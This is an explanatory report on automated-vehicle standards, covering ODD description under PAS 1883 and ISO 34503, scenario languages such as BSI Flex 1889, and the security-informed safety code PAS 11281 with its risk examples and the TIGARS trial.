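ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023) keeps the three branches and the rule on broad attributes, and adds requirements for the format of a description. These include a "definition mode", which determines how to treat anything the description omits. As Skoglund, Warg and colleagues explain in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025), a restrictive definition includes only what it lists, whereas a permissive one includes everything it doesn't exclude. The Capri pods could therefore run in fog if the project's text were read as permissive, but not if it were read as restrictive.

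A statement can include a condition, exclude it or make it depend on another condition. The 2020 edition let authors record such dependencies in a prescribed format, and ISO requires them to do so. A better Capri description might include a ten-minute average wind of up to 12 m/s, exclude gusts above 15 m/s, and allow snow on the ground only if it is less than 2 cm deep (these limits are invented for illustration).

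ISO also distinguishes the ODD from the conditions that actually occur. The "target operational domain" covers conditions where the vehicle will operate, and the "current operational domain" covers those around it at a given moment. If heavy snow sometimes falls in the park, the target domain includes a condition outside the pods' ODD, and the operator needs a plan for it. ISO is inconsistent about which is usually larger, expecting the target domain to extend beyond the ODD in one passage and the reverse in another.

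The system or its dispatcher must be able to compare current conditions with the ODD, and ISO adds that monitoring should forecast an ODD boundary early enough to act. For example, the 2020 edition describes a vehicle with a maximum speed of 70 mph in dry conditions and 40 mph in rain. If the vehicle starts braking only when rain begins, at a gentle 2 m/s² (an assumed figure), it will exceed its wet-weather limit for 6.7 seconds and about 165 m.

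Authors must now provide an objective measurement for every attribute. ISO is less strict about the finer categories and now only recommends much of what the 2020 edition required. It added air temperature, roadside snowbanks, and zones for ports and freight distribution centres. Because names for roads vary between countries, users must define the road types they use.

BSI rewrote PAS 1883 once the international standard was in place. The 32-page new edition, BSI's *Operational design domain* (2025), came out on 13 March 2025. BSI (2025) describes it as guidance that explains the ISO grammar further, adds examples and removes content that ISO had superseded. BSI withdrew the old edition on 25 March, according to its catalogue entry for BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020).

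BSI's consultation page for the draft, *PAS 1883 Operational design domain*, promised detailed examples of how to describe wind and rain over space and time, detail that the Capri example lacked. It also proposed extra attributes for types of motor vehicle and for vulnerable road users. But the new edition is only a guide, so developers who want to claim compliance now have to use ISO 34503, which is available to buy.

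### Companies, tools and regulators

Oxbotica's 2021 assessment, which covered PAS 1881 and PAS 1883:2020, is still the clearest example of a UK developer using the taxonomy. More recent use is mostly indirect, through software tools and data formats.

The most important of these is OpenODD, a machine-readable format from ASAM, an association that writes standards for automotive development and testing tools. ASAM (2025) released version 1.0.0 in April 2025. OpenODD can represent an ODD in a spreadsheet or in YAML, a plain-text data format, and translate between the two. Volkswagen and Bosch helped to write it, along with three members of the PAS 1883 steering group: WMG, the Met Office and the National Physical Laboratory.

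Volkswagen is also putting OpenODD into practice. Automotive Testing Technology International reported in 2026 that Andreas Richter, who manages the company's ODD work, had described at an event its implementation at MOIA America, Volkswagen's autonomous-mobility affiliate. According to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, he complained at the same event that the industry was still unclear about terms such as "ODD", "taxonomy" and "service area". He also called OpenODD "taxonomy-agnostic", so adopting it does not commit a company to the categories in ISO 34503.

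Another ASAM product, the OpenLABEL system of tags for driving scenarios and sensor data (ASAM, 2021), still refers to the 2020 edition. Many of the tags have no definition of their own. GAIA-X 4 PLC-AAD's *openlabel Classes*, a list of 243 classes, gives only "Refer to BSI PAS-1883 Section 5.3.3.d" for artificial illumination. To learn what such a tag means, a reader has to find the 2020 edition, which BSI has withdrawn.

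There is less evidence of use by regulators. China has its own national standard, GB/T 45312—2025, on "operational design conditions", which an ISO annex explains as an ODD extended to conditions inside the vehicle. OpenODC's *Open Platform for Automated Driving Operational Design Conditions*, an open-source project that follows the Chinese standard, says that each manufacturer declares its conditions in its own format, so regulators and test laboratories cannot compare them directly. A common taxonomy should prevent this, but only if manufacturers adopt it.

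Skoglund and colleagues used the ISO 34503 taxonomy as the starting point for templates in Pkl, a configuration language from Apple. Their template has no default for the side of the road on which traffic drives, so an author who forgets to specify it can't produce a valid ODD. It also rejects values outside a set range. They built it because ISO 34503 relies on natural language and has no standard way to exchange descriptions between tools. OpenODD now offers one, although the paper by Skoglund and colleagues still treats it as a draft.

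*Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026), a study of whether AI models that interpret images and text can recognise driving conditions, also uses part of the ISO taxonomy. It adds concepts from the development of driving systems to describe complex scenes in more detail.

### Another way to divide up the road

A well-known alternative is the six-layer model from PEGASUS, a German research project. Its layers are road geometry, traffic infrastructure, temporary changes to either, moving objects, environmental conditions and digital information. The model covers much the same subjects as PAS 1883:2020 but groups them differently. PEGASUS has separate layers for temporary changes, such as roadworks, and for digital information, whereas PAS 1883 puts roadworks under scenery and connectivity under environmental conditions.

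The six layers are more convenient for someone building a simulated road, who can start with the road surface and add cones later, while the three branches are easier for a council or an insurer to remember. Neither arrangement makes a vehicle safer, and a developer can translate most entries from one to the other.

*From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) raises an objection that applies to both. An ODD lists the conditions a vehicle will meet, but generally not what the vehicle must be able to do in them. An ODD that includes roundabouts does not specify whether the vehicle must give way, change lanes or let an ambulance through. The paper proposes 21 behaviours to combine with the conditions. Khastgir anticipated part of this objection with a note that lets authors include abilities such as changing lanes or turning right, but does not require them to. The UK programme deals with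 behaviour mainly in a separate document, BSI Flex 1891.

### Completeness, measurement and combinations

No list can contain everything a vehicle might encounter. ASAM accepts this in its OpenODD concept paper and, for completeness, asks only that each description place every attribute in the chosen taxonomy either inside or outside the ODD, with a sharp boundary. This rule is sensible, but it can't reveal a hazard that the taxonomy omits. The 2020 edition of PAS 1883 mentions freezing rain and hail only in a note, as conditions that authors may consider, so a description could cover every required attribute and leave out both. ISO's answer is that a vehicle needs a fallback manoeuvre for when it leaves its ODD, but this helps only if the vehicle detects that it has left.

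Even the listed conditions are difficult to measure. Khastgir points out that "visibility" describes human sight and applies directly only to sensors that use visible light, so an engineer learns little about a radar from a 500 m limit. The 2020 edition gives no unit for traffic density. ISO's requirement for objective measurements solves this problem within a single description, but two companies can still choose different measures for the same attribute, and a regulator would then struggle to compare their descriptions.

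Combinations of conditions are the hardest problem. Khastgir advises developers to consider how conditions act together, such as heavy rain with a strong breeze. Five bands of rain, 13 of wind, three levels of light and seven types of drivable area produce 1,365 combinations, which is too many to check by hand even before the developer adds junctions or pedestrians.

Software can do part of the work. Rafie, Schindler and Rausch (2025), in *VeriODD*, built a tool that translates an ODD into logical formulas and passes them to a solver, a program that determines whether a set of statements can all be true together. Their example is a parking assistant. The supported conditions are a curved space more than 12 m long. The unsupported conditions are a puddle or snow on the surface *and* a position on the hard shoulder or partly in the vehicle's lane. The vehicle is within its ODD if the supported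 conditions hold and the unsupported ones don't:

ODD = supported ∧ ¬unsupported

The solver finds a contradiction for a curved, snow-covered space 13 m long on the hard shoulder, so the vehicle must not park there. The same snowy space would be acceptable away from the shoulder and the lane, a distinction that a checklist could not make.

Rafie and colleagues checked up to 5,000 situations against ODDs with as many as 1,000 variables, and running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of situations. They also tried the tool on a carmaker's confidential material and report that it worked. This is good evidence that the logic can handle large descriptions. But the solver does not verify the data it receives about current conditions. If a camera mistakes snow for pale concrete, the tool will check whether the ODD allows concrete, not snow.

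### From conditions to test scenarios

Testers also use an ODD description to decide what to test. They construct scenarios, many of them in simulation, that combine some of the conditions in the ODD with behaviour and events. They use scenarios because driving until the statistics are convincing would take too long. WMG's manual for its scenario language cites an estimate that an automated system would need to cover 11 billion miles to demonstrate that it was 20% better than human drivers.

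BSI Flex 1889 provides a structured form of English for describing scenarios. The first version, BSI's *Natural language description for abstract scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022), set out the required and optional attributes of a description. For the Capri pods, a tester might specify a shared path, daylight and rain at 9 mm/h, and have a cyclist cross from the left when the pod is 10 m away. Repeating the test with rain at 11 mm/h would show whether the pod detects that it has left its ODD. ISO recommends testing inside the ODD, across its boundary and outside it.

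The second version, BSI's *Formalised natural language description of scenarios for automated driving systems*, is for testers and auditors as well as developers. Users of the scenario database Safety Pool can already press a button to produce a Flex 1889 description of a stored scenario, according to its *Generate Flex1889*. The BSI document does not cover how to assess or approve a system as safe, so two testers can run the same scenario from the same description and still disagree about whether the vehicle passed.

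## PAS 11281: cyber security as part of vehicle safety

Test results are good evidence about a vehicle only if nobody has since tampered with its software or the data it receives. PAS 11281 gives recommendations for managing security risks that could make road transport unsafe. BSI published it in December 2018, about seven months before announcing the CCAV programme. The Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI), then the government's protective security authority, sponsored it, and four engineers at the safety consultancy Adelard wrote it. BSI's *Connected automotive ecosystems* (2018) lists McLaren, Highways England, the bus company Stagecoach and the National Cyber Security Centre among the steering group's members. CPNI's successor, the National Protective Security Authority, sponsored the April 2026 revision, which aligned the document with the programme's standards.

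PAS 11281 is closely related to PAS 1885, a 2018 specification on the principles of automotive cyber security that, according to the IET, the Department for Transport sponsored. PAS 1885 also deals with confidentiality and privacy. PAS 11281, a code of practice, covers these only when a breach leads to danger, as when stolen design documents help someone plan an attack. However, it applies to a wider range of systems, covering the whole "connected automotive ecosystem", including roadside equipment, garages, digital services and farm vehicles.

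### Why a safety case needs security

"Security-informed safety" means taking security into account when managing safety risks. Safety and security developed as separate disciplines, with safety engineers concerned mainly with accidents and security specialists with deliberate harm. Under the 2018 edition, safety engineers can no longer assume that a system is out of an attacker's reach because it uses custom-built hardware or has no outside connection.

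A safety case that considers accidents but not deliberate attacks is incomplete. Engineers conventionally argue that a hazard is unlikely because its causes are rare and barriers exist to stop an accident. An attacker can trigger a cause on purpose and disable a barrier at the same time. Attacks seldom create new kinds of hazard, but they change the likelihood of existing ones, including some that engineers had dismissed as too unlikely to consider.

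BSI summarises this as "if it's not secure, it's not safe". The slogan is stricter than the recommendations, under which organisations should reduce security risks to a tolerable level but need not eliminate them.

### How Adelard derived the recommendations

Adelard sets out safety cases as claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement about the system, and the argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Suppose a company claims that its shuttles stop safely when they lose their data connection, and its evidence is 200 successful test stops. As part of its argument, the company must show that the shuttles in service run the same software as the test shuttle. If someone could alter that software unnoticed, the 200 stops would no longer support the claim.

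*Security-Informed Safety* (Bloomfield, Bishop and colleagues, 2018) explains how the same method was used to plan the standard. The top-level claim was that there is justified confidence that security issues do not pose unacceptable risks to safety and resilience. Its sub-claims covered the organisation, its assets and skills, the development process, the assurance case, the product's future behaviour and the confidence of other parties. A set of principles supported the sub-claims, and the recommendations were derived from those principles.

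They then looked for gaps by comparing the result with existing guidance, including CCAV's 2017 cyber security principles and documents from the EU's cyber security agency, the US road safety regulator and the UK nuclear regulator. This is a good way to check coverage, but it doesn't show that the recommendations work, because the sub-claims rest on principles rather than data about attacks or accidents.

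Most of the advice is not specific to cars, and the authors produced a parallel code for railways from the same principles. A draft extract they printed in 2018 warned that some countries "may harbour malicious intent towards the UK", but the published automotive edition does not include this warning. An annex matches CCAV's principles to the clauses of PAS 11281. Some of its references look like leftovers from an earlier draft, including one to clause 9.4, although the document ends at clause 8.

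### The six areas

The recommendations start with policy and culture. A board member or equivalent should be responsible for security-informed safety, and the organisation should document how much risk it will accept. It should pass security requirements down the supply chain through contracts. Every safety case it produces should include evidence that it has managed security risks adequately.

During development, the risk assessment should cover hacking, deception of staff, substituted components and physical attacks. It should also cover people who cause harm without meaning to, such as criminals whose ransomware disables a safety system. Entertainment systems and other products with no safety function may need the same care, because an attacker could use them to reach something more important. Someone who did not develop the product should review it, although the reviewer can work for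 the same organisation.

Maintaining defences takes more continuous work than safety engineers are used to. A safety barrier usually remains adequate until the assumptions behind it change, but a new attack tool can suddenly make a security control obsolete. Organisations should therefore monitor threats, accept reports from outside researchers, review their assurance cases at least once a year and verify that every update is authentic before installing it. Owners also have a financial reason to install updates, because the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 lets insurers limit or exclude cover for damage that results directly from a failure to install a safety-critical update.

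Most of the recommendations describe an outcome and leave the method open, but those on incident management include some deadlines. Staff should assess a suspicious event within 24 hours and rehearse the response plan at least once a year. They should also examine warranty returns for signs that an attack caused the fault. The organisation should protect its response systems too, because attackers sometimes target the response team as well as the product.

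For secure and safe design, PAS 11281 mainly recommends that safety should not depend on any single component. A part with no safety function should not be able to make a safety-related part behave dangerously, and the vehicle should remain safe without outside services such as satellite positioning. The vehicle should also keep records that an attacker can't alter.

The last area is the wider ecosystem. An organisation should assess the risks its products pose to others and responsibly disclose any weaknesses it finds in other companies' products. Bloomfield and colleagues call this being a "good citizen". Disclosure is sensible because many vehicles share components, so a weakness that one company keeps to itself could cause an accident in another's vehicle.

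An organisation can leave out a design measure it judges disproportionate, provided it records the reason. This flexibility makes the code usable by small suppliers as well as carmakers.

### Where safety and security conflict

Safety engineers usually publicise a hazard so that everyone with the same equipment can act, for example by grounding an aircraft. Security specialists often withhold details of a vulnerability until a fix is ready, because publishing them would help attackers. A flaw in a braking controller could be both a hazard and a vulnerability. BSI advises organisations to share enough information that secrecy does not compromise safety, but its advice does not specify who should learn of the flaw first or how long others should wait.

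Safety and security specialists also estimate risk differently. Safety engineers can often measure how frequently a component fails and expect the rate to stay fairly stable, but the risk of attack shifts as attackers adapt and their number and tools change. The 2018 edition suggests designing a system to withstand attackers up to a stated capability, using a five-level scale from the National Cyber Security Centre. Level 4 might be an organised criminal group that can spend several person-weeks on an attack, and level 5 a hostile state that can spend several person-years. An organisation might decide that it cannot prevent level 5 attacks and instead plan how to stay safe during them and recover afterwards.

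Security and safety can conflict over what a system should do when it fails. A door that stays locked during a power cut keeps intruders out but could trap people in a fire. Software updates can also create a conflict, because a quick update closes a vulnerability but leaves less time to check its effect on safety. BSI recommends having enough people available to update the safety case without delaying the fix.

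BSI's general rule is that organisations must not weaken safety requirements for security. This works for the locked door but is less helpful when both choices protect someone. If a car calls the emergency services at the slightest sign of a crash, its occupants are more likely to get help, but many false calls could delay help for others. Blocking suspicious callers might also block a real one. PAS 11281:2018 acknowledges that the rule doesn't address whose safety is being protected, and recommends fallback arrangements and recovery plans.

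### When the accelerator and brakes fail together

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, rates a hazard on three factors: the severity of the harm, the driver's exposure to situations where the fault is dangerous, and how easily people can control the outcome. The result is an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A, the least demanding, to D. An annex to PAS 11281:2018 explains how security can change each factor, with examples that include a car accelerating by itself when its brakes have failed.

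Suppose that each of these faults occurs at random once in 10 million hours of driving (all the rates here are assumed). If the faults are independent, the chance of both in the same hour is:

10⁻⁷ × 10⁻⁷ = 10⁻¹⁴

A million cars, each driven 400 hours a year, would experience the combination about once in 250,000 years. Engineers could reasonably ignore it and assume that the driver can brake when they rate unwanted acceleration. With life-threatening severity, high exposure and easy control, the hazard would be ASIL B under ISO 26262.

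Now suppose a weakness in the car's internal network would let one attacker cause both faults. The faults are then no longer independent, so multiplying their rates gives the wrong answer. If a successful attack occurred once in a billion hours, the same fleet would have both faults together about every two and a half years, 100,000 times as often as if they were independent. Because the driver could no longer stop the car by braking, controllability would fall to the worst category and the rating would rise from B to D, even though the brakes were no less reliable than before.

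The attack rate is the least reliable number in this calculation. An average also does not account for the possibility that one attacker affects thousands of cars of the same design on the same day. BSI concludes that a rating based on random failures might be insufficient, but the annex has no rule for how far to raise it.

A backup computer protects against a random fault in the main one, but a single attack could disable both if they have the same weakness. Separating the safety functions from the car's other networks is often more effective. For example, a one-way gateway can send the car's speed to the entertainment system, which uses it to adjust the volume, without giving that system any access to the safety functions. The safety case then needs evidence that the separation works.

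### Comparison with ISO/SAE 21434

The main international standard for vehicle cyber security is ISO/SAE 21434, published in August 2021. The table follows a comparison in the slide set *PAS 11281* by Stroud (2025), who co-wrote the PAS.

| | ISO/SAE 21434 | PAS 11281:2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Road vehicles | The connected automotive ecosystem |
| Threats | Safety, financial, operational and privacy | Safety only |
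| Guidance | A general framework for managing risk | Specific advice on security controls |
| Subjects the other lacks | Risk assessment methods, validation of cyber security, work divided between companies | Secure and safe design, maintaining defences, contributing to the ecosystem |

The two documents are complementary. A carmaker could use ISO/SAE 21434 to organise its security work and PAS 11281 to decide what to build and how to connect that work to the safety case. However, PAS 11281 is specific only to a degree. Stroud also describes it as focusing on requirements rather than mechanisms, and the 2018 edition refers readers to other standards for many technical details.

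### A place in UN guidance

The clearest official recognition of PAS 11281 is in guidance on UN Regulation No. 155. *UN Regulation No. 155* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) covers the approval of a vehicle's cyber security and of the manufacturer's system for managing it. It became mandatory in the EU for new vehicle types in July 2022 and for all new vehicles in July 2024.

A separate interpretation document explains how to apply the regulation. Stroud quotes three passages from it that name PAS 11281:2018. The PAS "may be applicable" to assessing and treating risks, and it "may be utilised" for testing a vehicle type's cyber security. The third passage suggests it for justifying the design decisions that protect the vehicle. The wording is permissive, so a manufacturer can seek approval without using the PAS.

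In 2021 WP.29, the UN's vehicle regulation forum, formally adopted the document that Stroud calls a proposal, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for an interpretation document to support the cyber security UN Regulation* (2020). WP.29 has amended it several times since. GlobalAutoRegs records that the 2022 changes took account of the final ISO/SAE 21434, and its *Proposal for an amendment to the Interpretation Document* (2024) covers an extension to motorcycles and similar light vehicles. The passages Stroud quotes come from the 2021 text and cite an edition that BSI has now replaced.

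The three passages suggest that WP.29 considered the PAS a useful aid, which is a more modest conclusion than Adelard's claim that its work on security-informed safety has influenced international standards and regulations. The PAS could also affect suppliers indirectly. Only vehicle manufacturers can obtain approval under the regulation, but they must pass security requirements on to suppliers that could introduce a risk, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*. The 2018 edition of PAS 11281 suggests that a contract could require a supplier to comply with all or part of it.

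### The TIGARS trial

The most detailed public account of PAS 11281 in use comes from Adelard, which wrote the PAS. Adelard's *TIGARS* describes an international project on the assurance of self-driving vehicles, which Adelard led and CPNI partly funded. The team applied part of the PAS's approach to an experimental vehicle. In *Impact of security on safety*, Bloomfield, Bishop and Fletcher report using a "Hazop", a structured review in which specialists consider what would happen if each flow of data were missing or wrong. They added malicious acts to the possible causes and included security experts in the team.

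The review concentrated on the machine-learning components, such as the one that detects objects. It found that an attacker who could change these components' inputs or outputs would be a credible threat. One hazard was too-frequent emergency stops, which could be dangerous in the middle of a junction. Hardware failure and interference could both contribute to this hazard, and the team recommended checking that the camera feed was live and the image good enough. These checks would also help with ordinary faults, which is a practical reason to analyse safety and security together.

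The team assumed a sophisticated attacker with expert knowledge of the vehicle, since anyone can buy a production car and study it. But the test vehicle was a research prototype that followed no automotive standards, and the team acknowledged that a more mature system might have produced different results. They also expected the PAS to be "challenging for industry" and advised developers who lack the necessary processes or information to consider a partial version of it suited to their project.

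There is much less public evidence that manufacturers or road operators have used PAS 11281. McLaren, Stagecoach and Highways England helped shape the 2018 edition as steering group members, but this doesn't show that they later followed its recommendations.

### The 2026 edition

BSI had planned to review PAS 11281 at least every two years, but the first revision took more than seven. In the meantime, ISO/SAE 21434 and UN Regulation No. 155 changed what manufacturers needed from it. *PAS 11281*, a notice from the garage equipment trade body GEA, announced a four-week public consultation for October 2025.

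The draft gave security and safety clearer roles. In BSI's *Connected automotive ecosystems* (2025), security managers identify threats, vulnerabilities and possible mitigations, while safety managers assess the consequences and manage the safety risk. Each can also alert the other to new problems. The draft distinguished products installed in a vehicle from external services the vehicle uses. It counted a camera reading a road sign as communication with the outside world, but excluded the security of the networks that carry data to the vehicle.

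BSI (2026) describes the published edition as an update based on an analysis of other security standards. It remains a code of practice for the whole ecosystem, and its stated scope now explicitly includes cyber, cyber-physical and physical security risks. This is partly a change of emphasis, because the 2018 edition already recommended managing physical threats and threats from staff. BSI's summary does not mention that the draft excluded network security.

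The new edition is also free, whereas BSI charged for the old one. DIN's *Connected automotive ecosystems* (2018), an entry in a German standards catalogue, lists the 2018 edition from €133.60. A garage or a small software supplier may have been less willing than a carmaker to pay that for a voluntary code.
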